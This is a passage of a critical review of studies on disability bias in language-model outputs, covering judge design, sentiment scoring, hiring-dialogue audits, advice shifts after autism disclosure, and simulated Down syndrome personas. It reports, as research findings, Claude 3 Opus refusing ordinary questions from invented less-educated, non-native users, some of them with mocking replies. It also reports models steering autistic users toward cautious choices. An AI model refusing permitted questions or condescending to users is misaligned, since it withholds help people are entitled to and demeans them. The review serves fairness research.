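A more serious problem in *AccessEval* is that the judge had different instructions for neutral and disability answers. It was told to grade neutral answers as an expert in general user experience, and disability answers as an accessibility expert checking for practical, disability-specific accommodations. The instructions also included a sample evaluation, which gave 8 out of 10 in the neutral version and 7 out of 10 in the disability version. If the judge leaned towards the sample score, disability answers would score lower even if they were equally good. Grading some answers under both sets of instructions would show how much of the gap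 this explains.

Comparisons among the nine disability types are safer, because the judge's instructions and the neutral answers were the same for all of them. Some of the mistakes behind these scores are obvious without a judge. Models suggested screen readers, which read text aloud, for people with hearing impairments, and captions for people with visual impairments. One answer listed credit cards with special mental health programmes that do not exist.

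Such mistakes may explain why models did worse on speech than on developmental disorders. Models can mix up the well-known devices for speech and hearing impairments. Telling somebody with a developmental disorder to "seek support and take small steps" may be useless, but a judge would find little in it to mark as incorrect. The researchers offer a similar explanation for the smaller gaps in mental health, where models made fewer errors about devices and answered more cautiously.

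### Does the word "impairment" lower the sentiment score?

VADER looks up words in a dictionary of fixed ratings, adds the ratings together (with adjustments for words such as "not" and "very") and converts the sum s into a score:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

Suppose the ratings in a helpful answer add up to 4, which gives a score of 0.72. The disability answer gives identical advice but repeats the word "disorder" three times because the question used it. If the dictionary rates "disorder" at −1, an invented figure, the sum falls to 1 and the score to 0.25, so *AccessEval* would count this as a worse answer.

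The word "impairment" can't explain the whole pattern. The questions about vision and hearing both used it, yet sentiment fell in 52% of pairs for vision and 67% for hearing. Related phrases may still lower the scores, since an answer about deafness is likely to mention "hearing loss", and "loss" is negative in nearly every other context. Replacing the names of conditions with a neutral word in every answer and running VADER again would be a simple test.

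A lower score may also reflect good advice. Sentiment fell most often in hospitality, in 66% of pairs. A wheelchair user asking about a cruise needs to know about steep gangways, narrow doors and ports with no step-free access, and an answer that mentions these problems will sound more negative than one that doesn't. A higher score isn't always better either. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* found that posts models wrote in the voice of disabled people were too cheerful compared with posts by real disabled people, which often described serious difficulties. A chatbot could therefore be too negative when it advises disabled people and too positive when it imitates them, and readers can't tell from a sentiment score alone whether its tone is justified.

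### Conversations between hiring managers

For their *ABLEIST* audit, Phutane and colleagues asked six models to act as a recruitment tool and present their reasoning as a dialogue between two hiring managers. The models were Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Every candidate was 35 years old, had five years of relevant experience and wanted a job as a school teacher or a software developer. The researchers varied the candidate's disability (blindness, cerebral palsy, autism or none), gender, nationality and caste to create 47 profiles, none with an intellectual disability. They generated five conversations for each combination of profile, job and model, 2,820 in total.

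The researchers developed eight measures of harm with help from four experts who had personal experience of disability. They labelled 165 conversations by hand, then used a GPT-5 model to label the rest. On 60 conversations that they had kept aside for testing, it agreed with the human labels for infantilization 85% of the time. These are the shares of conversations with each harm:

| Harm | What the conversation does | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
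|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Assumes that everyone with the disability is alike | 90% | Claude, 75% | DeepSeek, 97% |
| Infantilization | Doubts the candidate's competence or independence because of the disability | 71% | Claude, 34% | DeepSeek, 88% |
| Technoableism | Treats technology as a way to fix the disability | 92% | Claude, 68% | Llama, 100% |
| Anticipated ableism | Worries about how parents, clients or others will react | 82% | Gemini, 74% | Llama, 91% |
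| Ability saviorism | Presents nondisabled people as rescuers | 90% | Gemini, 77% | Llama, 97% |
| Tokenism | Values the candidate for adding diversity | 65% | Llama, 41% | GPT-4.1, 84% |
| Inspiration porn | Admires the candidate for having a disability or another marginalized identity | 46% | Llama, 30% | GPT-4.1, 65% |
| Superhumanization | Credits the candidate with extraordinary powers | 66% | Llama, 51% | Claude, 76% |

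At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, but the separate rates for each harm are much more informative. With eight measures, a combined figure this high is easy to reach. If each harm appeared independently in half of all conversations, 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, would contain at least one. The combined figure also makes Claude and DeepSeek look almost the same, although their infantilization rates were 34% and 88%.

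In the comparison group, candidates with no disability or other identity listed, 43.3% of conversations contained ableism. The rate is this high because their profiles still had a line for disability, marked as none, and the hiring managers sometimes remarked that hiring someone without a disability would save money on accommodations. Profiles without that line would have been a cleaner baseline.

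The paper also uses "infantilization" more broadly than people usually do, so the label can apply even if no manager treats the candidate like a child. In one example, a manager asks how a candidate would monitor students and whether "his disability" would "hinder that". The labelling rules count a harm as present even if the other manager immediately rejects the idea. The prompt demands an elaborate back-and-forth discussion, so one manager will naturally raise objections for the other to answer.

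The results are still harmful. If two real managers spent an interview debriefing discussing whether a teacher with cerebral palsy could supervise a class, when she had already done so for five years, they would be treating her unfairly even if they decided in her favour. But, as with hesitation in the story audit, the rates include doubts that the speakers later reject. A second label for whether the speakers ended up accepting the doubt would distinguish rejected doubts from accepted ones.

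Phutane and colleagues also compared the conditions, with 840 conversations for each. The clearest differences between autism and cerebral palsy were in the kind of stereotype:

| Harm | More common for | Size of the difference (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhumanization | Autism | 0.51 |
| Anticipated ableism | Autism | 0.47 |
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Autism | 0.31 |
| Inspiration porn | Cerebral palsy | 0.28 |
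| Technoableism | Cerebral palsy | 0.27 |
| Infantilization | Autism | 0.10 |
| Tokenism | Neither | 0.04 |
| Ability saviorism | Neither | 0.01 |

Gemini described an autistic software engineer as able to write "bug-free code". This matches the gifted but socially awkward stereotype that the German trainee teachers described. Candidates with cerebral palsy were more often admired for coping.

Infantilization, by contrast, hardly varied by condition and was almost equal for autistic and blind candidates. Perhaps any disability is enough to make the invented managers doubt a candidate. If so, they might have similar doubts about someone with an intellectual disability, but this is a guess. The doubts could be much stronger, because the diagnosis concerns learning and reasoning, or a model might avoid the subject as too sensitive. In any case, the two jobs would be a poor test, and an audit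 of intellectual disability should include jobs that more people with the condition hold, such as work in kitchens, shops and offices.

The eight measures score what the managers say about a candidate, which could be condescending without affecting who gets the job. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) tested decisions directly and found that ChatGPT consistently ranked résumés with disability-related honours below the same résumés without them. In one case, its output described a résumé with an autism leadership award as having "less emphasis on leadership roles". The audit predates current models and did not list intellectual disability among its conditions.

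### Word-association tests

An older method of finding stereotypes doesn't require a model to write anything. It uses an encoder, a model that turns a word or sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts usually get similar embeddings. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

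The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, compares these similarities. Researchers choose a set of pleasant words and a set of unpleasant words. For each word w that they want to test, they calculate

s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words.

A negative s means that the word is closer to the unpleasant set. They then compare a group of words X with a comparison group Y:

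d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across both groups.

With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Word | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| autism (X) | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| dyslexia (X) | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| tallness (Y) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| left-handedness (Y) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

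The averages are −0.15 and 0.15, and the standard deviation is 0.183, so d = −0.30 / 0.183 = −1.64. People usually call an effect of 0.8 large, whatever its sign. But d is a poor measure of the size of the underlying differences. If every s in the table were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be −1.64.

Brandsen and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, applied this test to 11 encoders, using terms related to conditions such as autism, ADHD, schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder. On average, the encoders associated these terms with words for danger, disease and badness. Words related to autism also had a negative association with honesty, which many people consider a typical strength of autistic people. In a separate test of whole sentences,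 "I have autism" had a stronger negative association than "I am a bank robber".

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* describes a similar result for BERT, an early encoder, which associated disability with negative stereotypes and represented it as a medical problem. These findings are useful history but weak evidence about what chatbots write today, because encoders produce numbers rather than text and chatbots go through further training.

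The same association can also have different causes. "Down syndrome" may be close to "danger" because people wrote that those who have it are dangerous, or because parents wrote about dangerous roads and doctors about dangerous heart defects. And a test of pleasant and unpleasant words is badly suited to detecting a pleasant stereotype. An encoder that linked Down syndrome with "sweet", "happy" and "loving" would do well on it, even if its associations exactly matched the "eternal child" stereotype.

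### Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes

BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, is a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes in the United States. A question in this style might describe two colleagues, one with an intellectual disability and one without, and ask which one forgot the meeting. The options are the two people and "can't be determined". In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so the last option is correct. The other version includes who forgot, and that person is the correct answer even if it goes against the stereotype.

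For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of the named people who fit the stereotype − 1).

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions and correctly chooses "can't be determined" 90 times. In the other ten cases it names a person, and eight of those choices fit the stereotype. Its bias score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.06. A model that always declines to guess scores zero. Declining is correct in a quiz, but the score doesn't measure how a model writes stories, where it has to invent what the characters do. The same model could decline to guess who forgot the meeting and then write a story in which the colleague with the disability needs a reminder from his mother.

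*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* points out that BBQ and similar datasets cover only some impairments. Disability as a whole accounts for 1,556 of BBQ's questions, or 2.7%. A model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still score 97.3% overall. A developer that publishes only an overall BBQ score therefore reveals almost nothing about disability. Even in a separate disability score, good results on other conditions could offset poor results on intellectual disability.

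## How a chatbot's advice changes when the user discloses a disability

Some people who ask chatbots for advice about a friend, a date or an argument at work mention a disability so that the answer will suit them better. Researchers can test how this disclosure changes the advice by sending the same question with and without it. The largest such test concerns autism. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 pieces of advice from six models and asked 11 autistic adults what they thought of examples. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test for intellectual disability, although there are some smaller, suggestive results.

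### Turning stereotypes into choices

The researchers took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier studies: that they have poor social skills or are introverted, difficult, dangerous, unusually intelligent or unintelligent, weird, obsessive, uninterested in romance, unemotional, creative, honest or mean. For each one they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the one about introversion, colleagues invite the user for drinks after a tiring day, and the user asks whether to decline and rest or go and bond with the team. Six models then each wrote 20 variations, which made 120 versions of every dilemma.

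A dilemma can reveal a stereotype only if the stereotyped trait affects which option a model recommends. If a model often tells autistic users to refer an upset friend to a therapist instead of comforting the friend themselves, the advice may reflect a stereotype that autistic people have poor social skills, or only an association between autism and therapy. Before mentioning autism, the researchers had the models advise one user who claimed the trait ("I have poor social skills") and another who claimed its opposite. If both users got the same advice, the dilemma could not be used to detect that stereotype.

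The advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Half of the exceptions were in the dilemmas about meanness, where only two models advised "mean" and "kind" users differently. The check also showed which way each trait shifted the advice, which the researchers could not be sure of beforehand. For example, all six models were more likely to tell introverts to stay at home, when they might instead have told them to go out more.

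The researchers then compared users who said they were autistic, in five phrasings, with users who said nothing about themselves. Each model answered every version ten times per condition, or 1,200 times per stereotype.

### How far the advice moved

Wohn and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure with this formula:

gap = |share with disclosure − share without disclosure| / the larger of the two shares

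Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining an invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers (74.3%) when the user disclosed autism and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5%) when the user did not, a difference of 58.8 percentage points.

The size of the gap depends on which option one counts. In the same answers, Claude advised accepting the invitation 308 times with disclosure and 1,014 times without, a gap of 0.70. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap is 0.74 for accepting and 0.53 for declining. Claude therefore looks less biased than Llama if one counts advice to accept, but more biased if one counts advice to decline. Percentage points avoid this problem, because the change is 58.8 points for Claude and 44.5 for Llama whichever option one counts.

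Disclosure changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, and 22 of those were in just four of the dilemmas. The table shows how often each model recommended the more cautious option in these four, first without disclosure and then with it:

| Model | Decline an invitation | Stick with a familiar favourite | Stay single or skip a date | Avoid a confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
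| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% → 74% | 62% → 93% | 39% → 57% | 35% → 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% → 77% | 59% → 94% | 29% → 46% | 45% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 74% | 64% → 95% | 29% → 33% | 39% → 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 49% → 69% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44% → 75% | 23% → 60% | 33% → 40% | 34% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% → 61% | 20% → 73% | 24% → 30% | 33% → 43% |

Disclosing autism changed the advice a great deal for invitations and new experiences, and much less for dating and confrontation. It made no significant difference in any model for the dilemmas about intelligence, in which the user wonders whether to attempt a hard problem or hand it to someone else. Claude advised giving up 679 times with disclosure and 682 times without.

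Some of the smaller changes are less certain than the significance tests indicate, because the tests treat all 1,200 answers as independent, and ten answers to one dilemma are likely to resemble each other. As in the story audit, part of the effect could come from mentioning any trait at all. That can't be the main explanation, because the effect was very large in some dilemmas and absent in others.

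A bigger limitation is that the models had to choose option A or B, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use can discuss both. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and several of their developers have since released newer ones.

### Do models treat "autistic" as another word for "introverted"?

Five of the six models were more likely to advise declining the invitation when users disclosed autism than when they called themselves introverted, shy or something similar. Claude gave this advice to 74% of the first group and 56% of the second, while Gemini gave it equally often to both. If the five models had simply taken autism to mean introversion, the two rates should have been about the same. All six models were also more likely to recommend a familiar favourite to autistic users than to users who called themselves obsessive or inflexible.

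The results for the confrontation dilemma, which Wohn and colleagues designed to test whether models treat autistic people as dangerous, fit that stereotype poorly. DeepSeek recommended confronting somebody to 69% of users who described themselves as dangerous, violent or threatening, and to 62% of users who described themselves as calm or safe. Disclosing autism instead lowered the figure from 67% to 57%. Llama's answers followed the same pattern. General caution about autistic users seems a better explanation than the stereotype that they are dangerous.

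The researchers also compared the two effects across the 120 versions of each dilemma, using a correlation coefficient, r. An r close to 1 would mean that the versions in which the trait changed the advice most were also the ones in which autism changed it most, while an r close to 0 would mean there was no such relationship. Some correlations were strong, such as 0.77 for creativity in GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for obsessiveness in Gemini, but the averages for the six models ranged from 0.01 to 0.33.

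Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotyped traits explain only part of the effect of disclosure. They suggest that models may also treat autism as a medical problem, or tell autistic users what autistic people supposedly want to hear. This is plausible, but the weak correlations are not strong evidence for it. With only ten answers per version in each condition, each result is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. A correlation would also miss a uniform effect. If disclosure made declining 40 percentage points more likely in every version, the correlation would be about zero even if a stereotype had caused the whole change.

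### What autistic people thought of the advice

The 11 interviewees were American adults aged 22 to 65, all with an autism diagnosis. The paper does not report whether any also had an intellectual disability. Each interviewee saw three charts of audit results, a model's stated reason for one of its choices, and three pairs of ordinary written answers, one with disclosure and one without in each pair. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so.

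Participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking somebody out, and thought such advice could do real damage, while another said it "kind of makes sense" in the scenario. A third appreciated caution because she didn't want a chatbot to push her into something that would lead to burnout. A fourth objected that the advice was "keeping you safe" but "not helping you be you". Some found the advice helpful in one situation and paternalistic in another.

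Interviewees tended to judge the model more harshly from the charts than from its written answers. One assumed from a chart that the model's reasoning was condescending, then softened when she read that its stated reason was the autistic person's comfort. Her first reaction may still have been right, because the stated reason is also generated text and may not describe what changed the advice. A model can also explain its advice considerately while giving the same advice to nearly every autistic user, whether or not they dislike going out.

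Someone who asks a chatbot for advice normally sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. A suggestion to spend a quiet night at home may be good advice for a tired person, but it is harmful if the same person gets it every week and gradually stops accepting invitations. One interviewee recommended asking each question twice, with and without mentioning autism, and comparing the answers. Most interviewees, including some of the harshest critics, said they would disclose their autism when asking for personal advice.

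### When does adaptation become condescension?

Ignoring a disclosure is not a neutral choice either. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell chatbots. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, had explained this to a chatbot and later mentioned feeling unwell. It suggested getting up and taking a walk. The same person had once mentioned having caregivers, and after that, every reminder to drink water before bed came with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. The chatbot adapted too little in one case and far too much in the other. (None of the 12 named an intellectual disability, though one selected "cognitive disability" on a questionnaire.)

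Many of these interviewees told chatbots what they needed instead of naming a diagnosis. They asked for outings with wheelchair access, or for text without stray punctuation because they used a screen reader. Some of the autistic interviewees also preferred to describe relevant traits. This makes condescension less likely because the model has to infer less. "Loud bars exhaust me" is a good reason to suggest a quieter place, while "I am autistic" doesn't show whether the person minds noise. But a diagnosis can be a convenient shorthand. A C4 spinal cord injury, for example, should indicate a good deal about which exercises are possible, though ChatGPT still suggested some that weren't possible for a person who had disclosed that injury.

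A chatbot arguably goes too far when it lets the label replace the person's own account of what he or she wants. If an autistic woman asks whether to join her colleagues for drinks, a chatbot could suggest going for just an hour or choosing somewhere quieter, and ask what she would like from the evening. That response uses general knowledge about autism but leaves the decision to her, whereas telling her to stay at home because autistic people need rest uses much the same knowledge to decide for her. The audit's A-or-B format ruled out the better kind of answer, so its results show which way models lean but not how often they would be condescending in a normal conversation.

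An AI tool can be condescending without being cautious or using simple language. Another of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees, an author with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit them, and it in effect told them to get better at taking criticism. A writing assistant also suggested that their biography describe them as an author "despite having" multiple sclerosis instead of "with" it. Both responses treated the disability as something to overcome, though this author is proud to be disabled and had not suggested that.

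### When the user discloses an intellectual disability

*I Am Not a Kiddo!*, which measured how answers to technical questions changed after a disclosure, comes closest to a direct test. The researchers wrote 26 disclosures, including "I have an intellectual disability," but no people with intellectual disabilities took part. Five models with downloadable weights answered 500 questions after each disclosure, so about 2,500 of the 65,000 comparisons should concern intellectual disability. The paper does not report results for these comparisons separately.

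It does give some individual results from its smaller test of commercial models. These use a combined score:

score = 0.60 × content loss + 0.40 × change in tone

The combined score gives content loss a weight of 0.60 and tone a weight of 0.40. Content loss covers missing notation, detail, technical terms and connecting words such as "therefore". The tone score counts analogies, phrases such as "simply put", remarks that underestimate the user and unrequested offers to adjust the level. After a user disclosed an intellectual disability, one GPT-5.2 answer about art scored 0.70 for content loss and 0.11 for tone. Its combined score was 0.46, of which content loss contributed 0.42.

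Eight of the 30 worst answers in this test followed a disclosure of intellectual disability, although only one in 11 answers overall did. Several factors weaken this evidence. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that produced large effects in the other models. All eight answers were about art, and they could come from as few as two questions, since each question went to five versions of the commercial models. An answer about art may also contain so little notation that leaving out a measurement or two counts as a heavy loss. The researchers also warn that some of these prompts may have hinted at a preference for plain language.

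A hundred people with some background in the subjects compared pairs of answers without knowing which followed a disclosure. In 82% of comparisons, they thought the answer given without a disclosure provided better access to the knowledge. However, they were not the readers who matter most here. A reader with an intellectual disability might learn more from the plainer answer given after a disclosure. Judging that would require asking such readers and checking whether the plainer answer kept the important facts.

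The autism audit also checked its intelligence dilemmas with users who described themselves in terms such as "cognitively limited" or insults such as "dumb". Claude told about 85% of these users to give up on the hard problem, compared with 37% of users who called themselves intelligent, and the other five models also gave this advice more often to the first group. Models that don't associate autism with low intelligence may well associate intellectual disability with it, so disclosing an intellectual disability might have a large effect in the dilemmas where disclosing autism had none. This is only a prediction, because few people would describe themselves to a chatbot with some of the words used in the check.

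None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot refuses to answer users with an intellectual disability or refers them to a carer. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) doesn't fill this gap, because it studies neurodivergent profiles supplied in a system prompt. Researchers could easily reuse the autism audit's method. A user with an intellectual disability could ask whether to open a bank account alone or wait for a sister's help, or whether to tell a support worker about a new boyfriend. Researchers could then count how often the disclosure changed the answer, and allow free-text answers so that readers could judge the tone.

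### When the user writes with limited literacy

A user with an intellectual disability may not disclose it but may write in short or muddled sentences. Many people without one also write this way, so experiments on literacy are only indirect evidence of how chatbots respond to users with intellectual disabilities.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), an early experiment, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when such a user was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending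 or mocking, and some imitated broken English. In one refusal, Claude told a user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and Claude 3 Opus is now several generations old. If the two rates can be combined, about one answer in 20 to the less educated, non-native users was a condescending refusal. That is a lot for a company with millions of users, but the less educated, non-native users still got an ordinary answer to most of their questions.

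More recent models show a subtler problem. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. Each question had many versions, some with precise medical terms and a clear structure, and others in the less technical, less organised wording of somebody who knows little about health. The models almost never refused or deflected a question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

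But the answers to the low-literacy versions left out slightly more. On scales from 1 to 5, where higher is worse, they scored 0.10 points worse for completeness and 0.08 points worse for practical guidance. A separate score for how much useful information the simplification had removed was 0.12 points worse. The scoring did not penalise plain wording, so these figures reflect missing content. Informal language by itself made almost no difference to completeness.

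These effects are small. On the score for removed information, the difference between the best and worst models was more than six times the effect of low-literacy wording. Some of the loss may be reasonable, since the high-literacy questions also gave clearer context, which made it easier to tell what the user needed. Still, the effect was in the same direction in all five models, and people who know little about health are the least likely to notice a missing warning or next step.

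Models may also copy a user's style. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which studied non-native English, found that poorly organised prompts with a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same qualities. A man with an intellectual disability who wants to understand a letter from his landlord could benefit from an answer in words like his own. But if he asks the model to write a job application, the application may have the same weaknesses as his request.

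## Simulated people with developmental disabilities: what they say and how they sound

Some designers and researchers have a model speak as a disabled person rather than give one advice. Most of these simulated people are autistic or have a physical disability. One system, Persona-L, creates characters with Down syndrome, and studies of it come closest to showing how models imitate people with intellectual disabilities.

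### How Persona-L works

Sun, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona-L has Entered the Chat*, presented a web tool that lets designers create a persona with Down syndrome and chat with it. The designer picks the persona's age, gender and job from menus, and chooses education, employment or family as the theme. The next page offers a choice of abilities, because Sun and colleagues think ordinary user profiles dwell on impairments and don't match how disabled people see themselves.

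GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, generates the answers using retrieval-augmented generation. If a designer asks Erica, a persona with a job, how she remembers her tasks, the software looks for relevant passages in a store of published accounts. The researchers collected these accounts from public sites such as those of the Canadian Down Syndrome Society and World Down Syndrome Day. The model then writes a reply based on the passages, Erica's profile and the conversation so far. The passages can supply facts that the model would otherwise get wrong, but the model still composes the sentences, so its usual style can remain.

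Sun and colleagues interviewed six designers and concluded that Persona-L could increase empathy but needed a better balance between abilities and limits, more openness about its data and more attention to tone. A designer who has never met anyone with Down syndrome can feel empathy for Erica without knowing whether she is realistic.

### What caregivers and professionals thought

Wu and colleagues showed a later version, which included a stereotype detector, to seven relatives of people with Down syndrome and three professionals who work with them. Each participant created three personas, one for each theme, and questioned one of them at length. Participants also rated six statements, including one about whether the persona communicated realistically, but the paper doesn't report the scores, so its findings depend on the interviews.

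Participants mostly thought the content was accurate. The personas mentioned visual schedules, checklists and social skills groups, which an occupational therapist recognised as supports she would expect to help. A special education assistant said that a persona's interest in Taylor Swift was "pretty accurate". Another participant said her stepbrother liked to help with cooking, as the persona did, although he would never say so. Others found the content correct but superficial. One mother thought it repeated a few points from websites about Down syndrome.

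The personas' speech was much less convincing. A teacher noticed that they kept giving an answer, then a reason, then a question in return, and she thought this suited a job applicant better than a child having a chat. Several participants wanted much shorter answers. People they knew would just say "we hang out" or "we play basketball."

Participants objected most to the personas' cheerfulness. One found it infantilizing that "everything has an exclamation point", and another noticed that one persona kept returning to music, dancing and family support without mentioning a struggle. A man whose brother has Down syndrome thought a real person might just say, "yeah, I like gym, I play soccer."

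However, some of the personas were 12 years old, and a bubbly child persona isn't evidence that adults are being infantilized. The paper doesn't separate complaints about child personas from complaints about adult ones. It also seems to have mixed up some speakers. For example, it lists one mother's son as ten years old, but quotes her on the jacket he wore when he went to high school. The general pattern is probably still right, since many participants made similar complaints, but the roles attached to particular quotations may be wrong.

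A simulated person can express the same fact in very different tones, and a check of the facts alone would miss the difference. Suppose Tom waters the plants at a garden centre and likes doing it. If his persona says, "The flowers are my friends, and I give them all a big drink!", he sounds like a small child. If it says, "I find watering rewarding because it allows me to contribute to the team", he sounds like somebody at an interview. If it says, "I do the watering. It's good", he sounds like a man answering a question about his job.

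### Can caregivers judge for people with Down syndrome?

None of the ten participants had Down syndrome. Wu and colleagues argue that caregivers are a "reliable and nuanced proxy" when a person can't give feedback directly, and cite studies in which parents completed questionnaires about their children's quality of life. But a parent can observe much of what those questionnaires cover, such as health and social life, and can only guess whether their child would feel insulted by a bubbly persona.

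The argument also applies only to people who can't answer for themselves. Most adults with developmental disabilities in the National Core Indicators survey communicated mainly by speech, so some adults with Down syndrome could very likely have told the researchers what they thought of a persona.

Participants disliked it when strangers consulted them instead of their adult relative. One said that when her grown son ordered a whiskey in a restaurant, the server asked the family whether that was okay. Researchers who ask relatives how people with Down syndrome talk have a better reason than the server did, but they also leave out the people they are asking about.

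People who know someone with a condition well can still be wrong about others who have it. Caregivers can disagree about what is realistic because each participant compared the persona with the people he or she knew, who ranged from schoolchildren to adults in their thirties. One thought that few people with Down syndrome could be waiters, while another called it a misconception that they can only sweep floors or pour coffee. She added that they usually turn down the coffee job when asked, because they want to serve.

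Caregivers' low expectations could also make a persona worse. One participant said she never thought of her brother or her clients with Down syndrome as good advocates for themselves. She may be right about them, but if developers responded to her comment by making personas that never spoke up, designers could easily conclude that such users have no opinions worth asking for.

Caregivers' evidence is still useful. They can tell whether a persona's daily support is plausible, and somebody has to interpret for people who don't use words. Wu and colleagues want people with Down syndrome to contribute to later versions of Persona-L, with suitable arrangements for consent and communication. They also suggest that it could present the views of caregivers or therapists, which designers might find easier to understand. That would make clear whose views designers were getting, but those who used only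 this version would hear even less from people with Down syndrome.

### Would simpler speech be more realistic?

The obvious response to the complaints is to make personas speak more simply. One participant wanted "no 10-letter words". Another had the impression, without measuring it, that the persona's speech was at least three standard deviations above a realistic level. On a bell curve, only about one person in 740 is that far above the average.

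Making every persona speak in three-word sentences would create a new stereotype. The occupational therapist had worked with some students who spoke only one or two words at a time and others who were far more verbal. Developers would do better to produce many personas and compare the range of their speech with the range in recordings of many people with Down syndrome.

A persona can speak in short sentences and still express complex thoughts and unhappiness. One participant said of people with Down syndrome that limited speech doesn't mean limited thinking. For example, "Bus was late. Boss got mad. Not my fault" uses only easy words, but it includes a cause, a complaint and a defence. A persona that said this would probably satisfy both the participants who wanted plainer speech and those who wanted personas to have bad days.

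The long, tidy answers may have little to do with Down syndrome, since chatbots write this way for almost everyone. Participants never saw a persona without a disability, so the interviews can't show whether this is the reason.

### Posts by models and posts by disabled people

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* includes this missing comparison, though for other disabilities. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B wrote social media posts introducing themselves and, for example, sharing the emotions they had felt that day. Each model wrote 360 posts simply as "a person" and 360 as a disabled person, with 60 each for autism, cerebral palsy, blindness, deafness, depression and unspecified disability. The researchers compared the 1,080 disability posts with 1,250 Reddit posts by people who identified themselves as disabled.

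The researchers measured sentiment with VADER, the dictionary-based program that *AccessEval* also used. They also used EmoLex, a dictionary that links words to eight emotions, including joy, sadness and fear. They used a classifier to detect signs of depression and a statistical test to find words that were unusually common in one set of posts.

Between 96% and nearly 100% of each model's disability posts were positive, while 53% of the real posts were negative. The classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in about 47% of the real posts and 4% of Gemini's. It found them in one of Mixtral's posts and none of GPT-4o mini's, although 60 of GPT-4o mini's posts were supposed to be by people with depression. The models favoured words such as "community", "journey" and "grateful", and the Reddit users favoured "job", "pain" and "doctor".

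Some of this gap probably comes from the type of post. The models had instructions to introduce themselves, and people usually do that politely. People often write to a forum because something has gone wrong. The study has no Reddit posts by nondisabled people, and those might also be much gloomier than a model's imitations of such posts.

Nearly all the posts that models wrote as "a person" were positive too. Constant cheerfulness therefore seems to be mainly a general tendency of these models, and this may also be true of Persona-L. It can still harm some groups more than others, because a cheerful woman with Down syndrome, unlike a cheerful hiker, confirms a stereotype that many readers already hold.

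The storyline of the simulated posts depended on whether the writer was described as disabled. In the disability posts, the writer typically faced a challenge, grew from it and reached acceptance. Gemini, writing as an autistic person, described being overwhelmed by noise and then wrote, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". A real autistic user wrote about being constantly close to a meltdown, with no lesson at the end. Posts written as "a person" mostly described a pleasant day, with a hike or a homemade pasta dinner.

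#### Too positive and too negative at once

The researchers also found that the models' disability posts were slightly less positive than their posts by "a person". In all three models, the disability posts contained a larger share of sadness words and a smaller share of joy words. They were still far more positive than real disabled people's posts.

As in *AccessEval*, the names of conditions may account for part of the extra negative emotion. The researchers list "blindness", "palsy" and "depression" among the emotion words that distinguish the disability posts. A sixth of the disability posts were also meant to be about depression, and those posts ought to sound sadder.

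The evidence that models wrote more about work when posting as "a person" is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4o mini sorted the distinctive words into topics, and the researchers checked the results. The highest-scoring words under "Work and Career" are "wait", "status" and "relevant", and one of the prompts for those posts contained "status". "Profession" and "career" also appear, but with lower scores. The difference in leisure is more convincing, since the words include "festival", "sunset" and "adventure".

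*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* appeared in a journal in April 2026, but the models it studied date from 2023 and 2024. The percentages for its main measures combine six kinds of prompt, with no separate results for autism or cerebral palsy.

### Which character does ChatGPT make autistic?

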